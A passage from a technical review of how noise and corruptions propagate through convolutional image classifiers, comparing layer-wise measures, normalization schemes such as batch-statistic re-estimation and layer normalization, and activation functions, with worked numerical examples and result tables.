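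They chose this noise because they wanted to prove that a trained network can be compressed, or replaced by one with far fewer adjustable numbers that gives nearly the same outputs. Compressing a layer introduces errors, and if those errors fade in later layers, the network can be compressed further. Their proof depends on the errors resembling independent Gaussian noise. In convolutional layers, reusing one compressed filter at every position would make the errors correlated, so they used filters that were nearly independent between positions. Pixel noise does not go through a similar step, so the experiment is better evidence about fresh noise in hidden layers than about noise from a camera.

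### Optimized and random changes in Inception v3

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the shifts caused by changes to the input pixels in Inception v3, a convolutional network that applies filters of several sizes in parallel. They were trying to protect this classifier with a denoiser, a second network that removes an attacker's perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

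Their first two denoisers were trained to minimize the remaining difference in pixel values. The one that did this better removed most of the perturbation but didn't help the classifier. On attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, it reduced the average pixel change from 0.044 to 0.016. Accuracy was 14.4% before denoising and 13.8% after, compared with 76.7% on clean images.

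Liao and colleagues ran four versions of each of 30 ImageNet pictures through Inception v3: attacked, denoised by a pixel-trained denoiser after the attack, denoised by a second method after the attack, and with Gaussian noise instead of the attack. At each layer, they divided the sum of the absolute shifts in activation by the sum of the absolute clean activations. The small perturbation left by the pixel-trained denoiser grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it was almost as large as the shift from the original attack and much larger than the shift from Gaussian noise.

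This can happen when a network stretches some directions in pixel space more than others. Suppose it stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and typical directions by a factor of 1. If a denoiser removes 60% of a perturbation of length 1 along the strong direction, the remaining 0.4 produces a shift of 4. Random noise of length 1 produces a shift of only 1.

The other denoiser learned to match the classifier's scores for the clean image instead of the image's pixels. Its output had more pixel-level error than the attacked image, but it shifted the top layer about as much as Gaussian noise did, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. The size of a pixel change did not reliably predict its effect on the last layers.

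The direction of the perturbation can explain the gap between the four curves, but a difference in reference cannot, because all four come from the same network and use the same measure.

### Stable channels in ResNet-18

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked at individual channels in a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For channel k of layer l, they divided the shift in the channel's output z by the change in the pixels:

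D = ‖z_{l,k}(x + η) − z_{l,k}(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

with normalized lengths. For fog and other corruptions, η stands for the whole change to the image. A channel's output counts as stable (their word is "robust") if D is below a threshold γ.

Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of stable outputs was high after the stem and fell with depth. The whole distribution of D moved towards higher values, so the fall does not depend on the choice of threshold. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for the other corruption types they plotted.

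However, the denominator is the pixel change, which is the same for every layer, so D tracks the absolute shift regardless of how strong the clean signal has become. Suppose three channels have D values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.4, so two are stable. If a later layer tripled every activation, the values would be 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and only one channel would be stable, even though the ratio of noise to signal would be the same.

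It is hard to say how much of the decline in ResNet-18 comes from scale. Batch normalization limits drift in scale by rescaling the channels inside each block, but the skip connections add the block outputs together, and the sum can grow.

This definition of stability also doesn't measure whether a channel is useful. A ReLU channel that outputs zero for both copies has D = 0 and counts as perfectly stable. Yang and colleagues test how stability affects predictions separately, by switching off the stable or the unstable half of the stem's channels.

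Yang and colleagues also compared the clean and corrupted activations of ResNet-50 using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between images matches in two sets of activations. By this measure, their training method brought the two sets closer at every depth. Multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so it could help to separate a loss of stability from a change of scale in the ResNet-18 experiment.

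### Signal and background in the same image

A measurement can also do without the clean copy. Fiorentinos, in *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Rhodes University, compares two regions of the same noisy image. The signal region contains the object, such as a handwritten digit or a tumour, and the rest is background. The signal-to-noise ratio of a layer is

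SNR = 10 log₁₀(mean activation in the signal region / standard deviation of the background activations),

averaged over images.

The simplest network in the thesis has ten convolutional layers of 128 filters and no pooling. Fiorentinos trained it for one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, at different noise levels. Converted from the logarithmic scale back to plain ratios, the results are:

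| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| After layer 1 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| After layer 5 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| After layer 9 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| After layer 10 | 2.0 | 0.89 |

The ratio falls by almost half under mild noise and rises slightly under very strong noise. Fiorentinos concludes that convolutional layers slightly distort fairly clean images but filter heavily corrupted ones.

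That is plausible, but the noise levels also applied during training, so the two columns come from networks with different weights. The stronger noise in the second network's training favored filters that average out noise. With the same weights and no nonlinearities, the two networks' ratios would have differed by a factor of five at every layer, as the noise does. They differed by a factor of 5.1 at the pixels but only 2.3 after the last layer. Either the different weights or the nonlinearities could have narrowed the gap.

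The amount of training also mattered. When Fiorentinos trained the network without pooling for ten passes at σ = 0.2, the ratio deep in the network fell to about 0.25 and accuracy dropped sharply. The results after one pass may therefore reflect a temporary state.

This SNR also does not capture the offset that rectified noise adds, because an offset that is equal everywhere in the background does not affect the standard deviation. In the earlier example, averaging 16 ReLU units with noise of standard deviation 1 only reduced the error from 0.71 to 0.42. If those units were the background of an object with an activation of 3, the SNR as a plain ratio would rise from 5.1 to about 21. A comparison with a clean copy would reveal the remaining error.

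In the experiments with pooling, the ratio usually jumped right after a max-pooling step and then fell in the following layers. For example, with one 2-by-2 pooling step after the second layer, the ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.3 at that step but ended at 1.7, below the 2.0 of the network without pooling. Max pooling selects the largest values, so the jump could reflect less variation in the background, a higher mean in the object, or both.

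Fiorentinos then tested nine larger networks on brain scans with outlined tumours, training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on each layer's activations to predict the tumour type. With added Gaussian noise of σ = 1.0, the SNR in VGG16 fell markedly with depth, but probe accuracy rose and was nearly perfect in the last layers. In DenseNet121, where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, probe accuracy stayed low throughout. Fiorentinos concludes that the SNR alone does not predict accuracy.

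A falling SNR in VGG16 therefore did not mean that the network had lost the information it needed. Later layers can reorganize activations that look poor by a simple measure. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, which considers optimized perturbations, similarly notes in its abstract that later layers can undo any bad choice of representation if the early layers map different images to different activations.

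SNR also rose and fell in the brain-scan networks without any added noise, because ordinary variation in the background tissue counts as noise too. In ResNet50, for instance, SNR peaked early and then declined on the original scans. Only the difference between the curves with and without added noise could isolate its effect, and even that would mix changes in signal and background.

### One shift, three answers

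The same shift can appear to fade or grow with depth depending on what it is compared with, even when the noise, the network and the images stay the same. Suppose noise shifts the activations of an early layer by 1 and those of a later layer by 2. The clean activations have length 10 in the early layer and 40 in the later one, so the shift falls from 10% to 5% of that length. The typical distance between two images' activations is 5 in the early layer and 8 in the later one, so the shift rises from 20% to 25% of that distance.

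| Measure | Early layer | Later layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift | 1 | 2 | doubles |
| Shift / length of clean activations | 0.10 | 0.05 | halves |
| Shift / distance between images | 0.20 | 0.25 | grows by a quarter |

All three rows are correct. They differ because activations have a part that is common to all images and a part that is specific to each one. Let C be the length of the average activation vector and V the root-mean-square length of the activations after subtracting that average. The mean squared length of the activations is then C² + V², and the mean squared distance between the activations of two randomly chosen images is 2V².

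If the lengths and distances in the example are root-mean-square values, the image-specific part V grows 1.6-fold, from 5/√2 = 3.5 in the early layer to 8/√2 = 5.7 in the later one. The common part C grows 4.2-fold, from √(100 − 12.5) = 9.4 to √(1600 − 32) = 39.6, and the noise grows 2-fold. Dividing the noise by the total length makes it seem to fade because the common part has grown so much.

Biases add to the part of the activations that images share, and so does ReLU, because its outputs are never negative. This is also why the noise in the random ReLU networks discussed earlier grew relative to the distance between images, even though it kept its size relative to the activations.

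The common part is the same for a cat and a dog, so it does not help distinguish them. For classification, the distance between images is therefore usually the better reference, and the measure G in the work on spatial pooling uses it. However, this distance depends on the set of images. Photographs of ships and cats may lie farther apart in a late layer than photographs of two dog breeds, so the same shift would look smaller in the first set. The distance also includes differences that do not affect the label, such as the colour of the sky.

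The length of the clean activations is easier to use because it requires only one image. Subtracting the average activation vector first would remove most of the problem, but computing that average again requires a set of images. Readers could calculate any of these ratios if papers reported the absolute shift, the activation length and the distance between images separately.

### Do the measurements conflict?

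The main results differ in several ways at once.

| Source | Network and images | Change | What the measure compares | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise at a hidden layer | Shift and clean activations | Relative shift falls |
| Liao and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | Optimized change, partly removed | Shift and clean activations | Relative shift grows |
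| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Gaussian noise, fog and others | Shift and pixel change | Fewer stable channels |
| Fiorentinos | Ten-layer network, MNIST | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | Object and background | Ratio worsens |
| Fiorentinos | Ten-layer network, MNIST | Gaussian noise, σ = 1.0 | Object and background | Ratio improves slightly |

The clearest apparent conflict is between VGG-19, where noise fades, and ResNet-18, where stability declines. The example above reproduces both results in one network. The pixel change is the same for both layers, so when the absolute shift doubles, Yang and colleagues' measure also doubles, and fewer channels pass a fixed threshold. Arora and colleagues' measure halves for the same shift. The two findings are therefore compatible, but the example does not prove that scale explains the difference between them.

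Where the noise enters could also contribute. Arora and colleagues added fresh noise to hidden layers, while the noise in ResNet-18 had passed through all the earlier layers. Researchers could measure this effect by applying both methods to one network. They would record the shift that pixel noise causes at some layer, then add independent random noise of the same length to the clean activations there. If the shift from pixel noise grows more over the next few layers than the random one, the earlier layers must have directed the noise into patterns that the later layers amplify.

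The strength of the noise also matters because the rules for small shifts fail for large ones. *APEX* reports that stronger noise in hidden layers suppresses information specific to the input, so the response reflects the model more than the sample. The shift may then stop growing because little of the original signal is left to disturb. This is another reason to be cautious about the MNIST results at σ = 1.0, where the noise is stronger than the digit.

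*The Shape of Noise*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that architectures differ in where they amplify and suppress noise. It introduces the Perturbation Evaluation Framework, which breaks down a vision model's response to corrupted images layer by layer. The framework is meant to complement benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C, because a network that amplifies noise in its first layers can have the same average error on them as one that amplifies it near the output. The experiments also include adding perturbations at intermediate layers and using the layer-by-layer results to choose where to stabilize a network.

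The nine networks in the Rhodes thesis also responded differently to the same added noise. But they differ in depth, normalization and connections, and Fiorentinos tuned each network's training settings separately. Those results cannot show, for example, whether DenseNet121 did badly because of its dense connections. Testing that would require networks that differ only in their connections, with the same images, noise and reference at every layer.

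## Training experiments on normalization: stored and per-image statistics

Researchers can swap a network's normalization layers while keeping the rest of its design fixed. The choice matters for noisy images because noise changes the mean and variance of the activations. Batch normalization still uses the values stored during training, while layer normalization recomputes them for each image.

### What happens to one channel

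For example, one channel in the first layer of a network with batch normalization might have pre-activations with mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images. The network stores this mean and variance. If the learned scale γ is 1 and the offset β is −1, the ReLU that follows outputs a nonzero value only where the pre-activation exceeds 1.

1. Pixel noise adds a variance of 0.5 to the pre-activations. It is independent of the image, so the variances add up to 1.5. The mean stays at 0.
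2. Batch normalization still subtracts 0 and divides by 1. Its output has variance 1.5 instead of 1.
3. If the values are normally distributed, the ReLU is now active at 21% of positions instead of 16%. By the formula for rectified noise, the average activation rises from 0.083 to 0.143.
4. The next layer also has a stored mean and variance, and both are now wrong. Suppose one of its filters adds up nine such activations, each with weight ⅓, and the nine are independent. After normalization with the stored numbers, the filter's output has a mean of 0.68 instead of 0 and a variance of 2.15 instead of 1.

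The mismatch has therefore grown from one layer to the next and now includes the mean. A filter whose weights sum to zero would cancel the change in the mean but not in the variance.

Replacing the stored variance with 1.5 returns the first layer's output to the range that later layers were trained on. The ReLU is again active at 16% of positions, and its average activation returns to 0.083. But the new variance can't separate the image from the noise. Dividing by √1.5 shrinks the signal's standard deviation from 1 to 0.82 and the noise's from 0.71 to 0.58, so their ratio does not change.

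### Re-estimating the statistics

In 2020, two groups measured how much accuracy this correction recovers. Both recomputed the batch-normalization statistics of pretrained networks on corrupted images, without using labels or changing the weights.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the old and new statistics. If n test images are available and the stored statistics count as N images, the variance becomes

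s² = (N · s²_stored + n · s²_test) / (N + n),

and the mean follows the same rule. With N = 16 and n = 8, the channel above would get a variance of 1.17, a third of the way from 1 to 1.5. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, computed new statistics from 32 randomly chosen images of each corruption and severity. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C agree closely:

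| Test images used for the statistics | Accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 76.7 |
| 8, blended with stored statistics | 48.6% | 65.0 |
| 32 | 48.7% | 64.9 |
| All 50,000 | 50.7% | 62.2 |

So part of the error comes from a shift in mean and variance that is easy to correct. The weights did not change, so the network's filters must still have extracted useful information from the corrupted images. Benz and colleagues also compared a layer's activations for clean and noisy copies of the same images. New normalization statistics made the two sets of activations more similar at all five severities of Gaussian noise.

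Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly. Corruption lowers its accuracy by 36.9 points, and the best correction recovers 11.5 of them, or 31%. Their conclusion that differences in mean and variance can explain most of the lost accuracy therefore seems too strong for this network. The results for corrupted images are also averages over all 15 corruption types, including blur and fog.

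The share is larger for noise on small images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a wide residual network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with new statistics for each batch of 200 images. The average gains by category were:

| Corruptions | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 |
| Blur | 14.4 |
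| Digital | 7.3 |
| Weather | 4.6 |

The hardest case was impulse noise at severity 5, where accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73%. Another method also retrains γ and β on the test images, but this raised the average gain over all conditions only from 12.17 to 13.29 points, so the statistics account for most of the improvement. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports a similar gain at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy rose 22.2 points to 79.92%, but its method also averages the scores for each image and its mirror image.

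### When re-estimation fails

The method needs several test images with the same kind of corruption, because the average over a mixed batch fits none of its images well. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, new statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

Small batches give unreliable estimates. Without blending in the stored statistics, ResNet-50 needed about eight images to do better than with no correction. With blending, even one image helped. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C experiments, accuracy rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 images to 83.35% with 128, but only to 83.62% with 512. The stored statistics gave 68.51%. All four figures are averages over six corruptions at two severities.

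Re-estimation can also lower accuracy slightly when there is little to correct. This happened in 7 of the 75 conditions, all of them mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus rather than noise.

Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023) found in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* that statistics from one corruption often reduce accuracy on another, unless the two are similar, such as different types of noise. They therefore trained a small network to recognize the corruption from an image's frequency spectrum, then used statistics prepared for that type. The method works on single images, and it raised a ResNet-20's accuracy on the Gaussian noise of CIFAR-10-C from 43.11% to 62.35%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The small network identified the corruption correctly only about half the time on CIFAR-10-C, but confusing Gaussian with shot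 noise has little effect on accuracy. The method's main weakness is that it needs examples of every corruption in advance.

### More than mean and variance

A channel's activations can have the same mean and variance as in training but a different distribution. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) matched the whole distribution. For each channel, they stored the percentiles of its activations on training images. At test time, they computed the percentiles of the current batch and mapped each to its stored counterpart, interpolating linearly between percentiles. A value at the 90th percentile of a noisy batch becomes the 90th percentile of the training values.

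On Gaussian noise of severity 3 in ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 classified 27.6% of images correctly with stored statistics, 45.5% with a new mean and variance, and 48.3% with matched percentiles. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the mean and variance. In a ResNet-50 with group normalization, however, which normalizes groups of channels separately for each image, percentile matching reduced accuracy on the same noise from 54.5% to 50.9%.

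Mehrbod and colleagues prove that percentile matching recovers the clean activations exactly if the corruption acts on each unit as an increasing function. A loss of contrast may come close to meeting this condition. Random noise does not meet it, because it can turn two equal clean values into different noisy ones.

### Is batch normalization itself to blame?

Without re-estimation, batch normalization often does worse under noise than no normalization. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, trained matching small networks with and without it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Under random pixel noise, the batch-normalized networks often stayed accurate at very low noise levels and then lost accuracy much more sharply than the others, most clearly on the digits. Stored statistics could cause this pattern,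 because the added variance grows with the square of σ and is negligible when σ is small. But the researchers did not re-estimate the statistics to test this.

Soleymani and colleagues offer a different, worst-case explanation. They prove that batch normalization can make a network's Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix enlarges any input. But in their simulations, only specially constructed pairs of inputs moved apart this way. For small random perturbations, the growth factor stayed nearly flat as depth increased. The proof also assumes that the network computes its statistics from the current batch. Trained classifiers usually run with stored statistics, so batch normalization only multiplies and adds constants, and the proof does not apply.

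*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with Gaussian noise in their hidden layers increase their weights to compensate, and that models with batch normalization are often less robust to this noise. A likely reason is that normalization scales the larger signal back down, which cancels the benefit of the larger weights. This applies to noise that arises inside the network, not to pixel noise, which larger weights would amplify along with the image.

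Schneider and colleagues reject the idea that batch normalization itself is the cause. On ImageNet-C, their batch-normalized ResNet-50 had the highest mean corruption error (76.7) with stored statistics and the lowest (62.2) with re-estimated batch statistics. The versions with group normalization (72.4) and with no normalization but Fixup initialization (72.0) fell in between. They suggest that networks without batch normalization undergo a similar internal shift, but one that is harder to correct because these networks store no mean and variance that would reveal it.

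### Layer normalization adjusts to each image

Layer normalization computes the mean and variance from each image, so it has no stored statistics that can become outdated. If noise raises the variance of a layer's pre-activations from 1 to 1.5, layer normalization divides them by √1.5 for that image. If rectified noise from the previous layer raises all the pre-activations equally, subtracting the new mean removes the increase. These corrections don't require other test images or knowledge of the corruption.

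The correction is coarser than re-estimating batch statistics, because one mean and one variance serve all the channels. Suppose a layer has two channels, both with mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and noise adds a variance of 1 to channel A and nothing to channel B. The variances after normalization are:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored batch statistics | 2 | 1 |
| Layer normalization | 1.33 | 0.67 |
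| Re-estimated batch statistics | 1 | 1 |

Layer normalization restores the average variance, but channel A is still too strong and channel B is now too weak.

Yoon and Lim give a related argument for why layer normalization reduces activation shifts. If noise shifts the pre-activation of unit i by ε_i, and the average shift in the layer is μ_ε, the shift after normalization is about

(ε_i − μ_ε)/s,

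where s is the standard deviation of the layer's clean pre-activations. They conclude that the shift has a lower upper bound than without normalization. But dividing by s shrinks the signal just as much, and batch normalization also divides by a standard deviation. Their approximation also assumes that the noise is much smaller than s, so it leaves out the increase in s that offsets stronger noise. The advantage over batch normalization must come from subtracting the current mean and using the current s.

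### The ResNet20 comparison

Yoon and Lim tested this by training a 20-layer residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images with five arrangements of normalization layers. The accuracies with ReLU, averaged over 30 training runs, were:

| Normalization | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 91.29 | 69.92 | 21.4 |
| None | 88.51 | 67.43 | 21.1 |
| Layer | 88.24 | 74.5 | 13.7 |
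| Batch, then layer | 90.65 | 74.34 | 16.3 |
| Layer, then batch | 89.73 | 72.55 | 17.2 |

Layer normalization reduces the loss by about a third. Results with SiLU are similar, with accuracy on corrupted images at 70.12% for batch normalization and 74.96% for layer normalization. The two arrangements with layer normalization directly before the activation function do best on corrupted images, which Yoon and Lim take as a sign that the benefit is tied to the activation. Stored statistics could also explain this ranking, because batch normalization just before the ReLU can pass on a mismatch in individual channels, while layer normalization there corrects at least the overall scale.

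The CIFAR-10-C column averages 19 corruptions, most of which are not noise. On the noise corruptions alone, Yoon and Lim report an accuracy of 50.3% with batch normalization, 53.27% without normalization and 62.05% with layer normalization. (These figures come from separate tables, where the averages over all corruptions differ from those above by up to about a point.) The batch-normalized network is less accurate than the unnormalized one under noise, although it is almost three points better on clean images. Layer normalization kept its lead in deeper versions of the network. With 44 layers, it scored 64.32% under noise, compared with 55.75% without normalization.

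Since the architecture, data and number of runs are the same, the comparison is good evidence that the choice of normalization affects accuracy under noise. The unnormalized networks are a weaker control because they needed a learning rate ten times lower to train stably. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from adjusting to each image at test time, since networks trained with layer normalization may learn different filters.

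The ResNet-20 of Rezaei and Norouzzadeh offers a rough check. It averaged 51.3% accuracy on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise with stored statistics, close to the 50.3% above. Using statistics chosen for the detected corruption raised the average to 65.7%, slightly more than layer normalization achieved. Correcting the statistics can therefore produce a gain of this size without changing the filters.

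### The cost on clean images

Layer normalization lowers clean accuracy by about three points in this comparison. Yoon and Lim attribute the drop to homogeneity, meaning that the activations of different images become too alike. For example, a layer of three units might have pre-activations (4, 2, 0) for one image and (2, 1, 0) for another. Layer normalization turns both into (1.22, 0, −1.22), which removes the information that the first image matched the filters twice as strongly. Batch normalization preserves the difference because it applies the same constants to both images.

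Their measurements fit this account. They computed the mean of the network's output for each image and then the variance of these means across images. This variance was 0.0001 with layer normalization and 0.00073 with batch normalization. The classes also overlapped more with layer normalization in a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's activations.

But homogeneity cannot easily explain the whole loss in clean accuracy. The network with batch normalization followed by layer normalization also equalizes the mean and variance of every image just before the ReLU, yet it loses only 0.64 points on clean images. The unnormalized network does not equalize them, and its clean accuracy is about as low as that of the network with layer normalization alone, though its lower learning rate may have contributed. Most of the three-point loss may therefore come from the lack of batch normalization.

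One benefit that Yoon and Lim themselves describe would then be missing. If a channel's pre-activations have the same sign for all images, ReLU no longer adds a useful nonlinearity to that channel. Batch normalization prevents this by centring each channel across images, which layer normalization does not do.

A layer that adjusts to each image inevitably loses some information. High variance can mean that an image is noisy or has strong contrast, and layer normalization removes it in either case. Yoon and Lim designed activation functions that use layer statistics but keep more of the differences between images.

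### Making activations Gaussian

Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, changed the shape of each channel's distribution as well as its mean and variance. Their "normality normalization" first normalizes as usual and then applies a power transform, a curve that makes a skewed distribution more symmetric. For a normalized value h, the transform is

((1 + h)^λ − 1)/λ if h ≥ 0, and −((1 − h)^(2−λ) − 1)/(2 − λ) if h < 0.

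With λ = 1, the transform changes nothing. With λ = 0.5, it turns 3 into 2 and −3 into −4.67, so it compresses large positive values and spreads out negative ones. For each channel, the layer estimates the λ that brings the values closest to a normal distribution. During training, it also adds Gaussian noise to the transformed values.

The motivation comes from information theory. Among all signals with a given mean and variance, a normally distributed one retains the most information after Gaussian noise is added. This does not guarantee better classification, because the retained information may not help identify the class.

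To test robustness, Eftekhari and Papyan added noise after the normalization in one layer of a trained network and measured the relative shift in later layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with noise added at layer 1, the relative shifts were:

| Layer | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 0.160 | 0.266 | 0.390 | 1.002 |
| With the power transform and training noise | 0.044 | 0.076 | 0.124 | 0.211 |

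The new method reduces the shift to about a quarter at layer 5 and a fifth at layer 17, but in both networks the shift grows from layer 5 onwards. In the VGG-19 of Arora and colleagues, by contrast, noise shrank relative to the activations. The difference may be partly due to what the shift is divided by. Eftekhari and Papyan measure activations right after normalization, which has already subtracted each channel's average over the training images. This removes most of what all images share from the denominator, so their measure is closer to one based on the distance between images.

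The new method also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.89% to 90.41%, without the usual random crops and flips of the training images. Tests on clean images showed that the power transform and the training noise each contributed to such gains. The robustness measurements do not separate their effects, and a network trained with noise in its hidden layers would probably resist similar noise even without the transform. The robustness experiments also did not test pixel noise. At test time the batch version uses a stored mean, variance and λ for each channel, and noise in the image can make all three wrong.

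## Training experiments on activation functions: element-wise functions and functions that read other units

Several groups have trained the same network with ReLU, SiLU, GELU and other activation functions and compared the results on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly mattered in shallow networks, but on ImageNet ReLU did clearly better than the smooth functions. Other researchers let a unit's output depend on its neighbours or on the whole layer, and some of these changes help much more than switching between element-wise functions.

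### Small differences on CIFAR-10

The 20-layer residual networks in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* differ only in their activation function. Each accuracy below is an average over three training runs on clean images, and the noise is Gaussian.

| Function | Clean | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91.49 | 60.48 | 24.06 | 13.55 | 11.00 |
| SiLU | 92.10 | 61.02 | 23.74 | 13.16 | 10.97 |
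| GELU | 91.98 | 59.35 | 21.82 | 12.87 | 10.32 |

The paper concludes that architecture and training matter more than the activation function, partly because all three networks lose 80 to 82 points of accuracy between clean images and σ = 0.5. But at σ = 0.5 all three are close to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes, so each network's loss is roughly its clean accuracy minus 10 points.

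The σ = 0.05 column is more useful. The three functions are within 1.7 points of each other there, and differences of this size can easily arise by chance. In Yoon and Lim's 30 runs of a similar network, accuracy under noise had a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs, so the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 points.

The GEM function with N = 7 stands out among those in the paper. GEM functions output zero for negative z and z · z²ᴺ/(1 + z²ᴺ) for positive z. With N = 7 this is close to a threshold at 1, since an input of 0.8 gives 0.03 and an input of 1.2 gives 1.11. The network with this function reaches 65.02% accuracy at σ = 0.05, 4.5 points more than ReLU, even though the function's steepest slope is about 4. A threshold well above zero blocks most of the rectified noise in units that should be silent, as a negative bias would.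 However, the network's clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower than ReLU's, and its advantage under noise is gone by σ = 0.15.

*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* compares a tanh network and a ReLU network that classify traffic signs and also differ in architecture. Under noise of 40 brightness steps (σ = 0.16), the tanh network kept 81.6% of its correct answers and the ReLU network kept 81.4%.

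### ReLU ahead on ImageNet-C

Yoon and Lim also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each function. The noise column averages the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Function | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.71 | 34.40 |
| Leaky ReLU | 77.83 | 32.87 |
| Mish | 77.41 | 31.24 |
| SiLU | 77.85 | 29.74 |
| GELU | 78.01 | 27.82 |
| PReLU | 74.99 | 23.28 |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed slope, usually 0.01, and PReLU learns that slope. Mish is a smooth function much like SiLU. GELU has the best clean accuracy in the table, but under noise its accuracy is 6.6 points lower than ReLU's.

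Tomasini and colleagues' suggestion about odd functions would predict the opposite result. Near zero, SiLU and GELU are closer to odd than ReLU is, and they turn weak noise into a much smaller positive offset. PReLU is also closer to odd whenever its learned slope is positive, and it does worst, though its low clean accuracy suggests that this network simply trained badly.

Strong noise can explain why the smooth functions lose their advantage. By the earlier formulas, GELU's offset at a clean pre-activation of zero is s/√(1 + s²) times ReLU's, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the pre-activation, so the ratio approaches 1 as s grows. Large values of s are plausible on ImageNet-C. The earlier edge filter halves pixel noise, so it reduces the middle severity, σ = 0.18, to 0.09. If the filter's clean responses have a standard deviation of only 0.05, batch normalization divides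 by 0.05, which raises s to 1.8 and GELU's offset to 87% of ReLU's.

That removes the advantage but doesn't put ReLU ahead. Small effects that compound with depth might do so. In the one-layer calculation, SiLU and GELU raised the noise relative to the signal by 3% and 4%, while ReLU left it unchanged. Yoon and Lim's CIFAR-10 results partly fit this idea. Under noise, ReLU's lead over SiLU grows from 0.1 points with 20 layers to 0.7 with 32 and 3.3 with 44. These are averages over 30 runs, and the last gap is about four standard errors. However, GELU beats SiLU by 1.5 points in the 44-layer network, even though GELU raised the relative noise more in the calculation.

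Chance is a greater concern on ImageNet because each function was trained only once. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 is almost the same function as ReLU, yet it scored 1.5 points lower. The gaps for SiLU (4.7 points) and GELU (6.6 points) are much larger, but a single pair of runs gives a poor estimate of how much scores vary by chance.

The training recipe could also favour ReLU. All the networks used the same learning rate and He initialization, which are standard choices for ReLU networks. According to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)*, SiLU was more accurate than ReLU on clean CIFAR-10 images in 20-layer networks but less accurate in 56-layer ones, possibly because the standard recipe made its training less stable. But on ImageNet, SiLU and GELU reached slightly higher clean accuracy than ReLU. If the recipe put them at a disadvantage there, it must have reduced accuracy under noise without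 reducing clean accuracy.

### The ranking depends on normalization

ReLU's lead disappears when layer normalization replaces batch normalization. These are Yoon and Lim's accuracies on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, with ReLU first and SiLU second:

| Normalization | 20 layers | 32 layers | 44 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 50.3 / 50.2 | 53.07 / 52.37 | 56.39 / 53.12 |
| Layer | 62.05 / 63.32 | 63.33 / 64.78 | 64.32 / 65.67 |

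With layer normalization, SiLU leads at every depth, by about 4 points on CIFAR-100-C. Without normalization, it leads by 1.4 points in a 20-layer network, but the deeper SiLU networks failed to train properly.

The size of the offsets may explain this. Layer normalization uses the current standard deviation, so the signal and noise together have a variance of 1 across the layer before the learned scale is applied, and s can't typically exceed 1. SiLU would therefore stay in the range where its offset is smaller than ReLU's. Stored batch statistics impose no such limit. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an easy test would be to re-estimate the batch statistics of the SiLU and ReLU networks on noisy images and compare the networks again.

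How activation functions rank under noise therefore depends on the normalization used with them. A comparison that uses only batch normalization can't show that ReLU is more resistant to noise in general.

### LayerAct

To protect images that saturate few units, Yoon and Lim designed LayerAct. It keeps the product form z · q(z) of ReLU, SiLU and GELU but computes the factor q from the whole layer. For unit i,

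a_i = z_i · q(n_i), with n_i = (z_i − μ)/√(s² + α).

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of all the pre-activations in the layer for the current image, and α is a small constant. LA-SiLU uses the logistic curve for q, and LA-HardSiLU replaces that curve with straight lines.

The three-unit layer from the one-layer analysis has clean pre-activations of 0.9, −0.3 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.51.

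1. The normalized values n are 1.37, −0.98 and −0.39.
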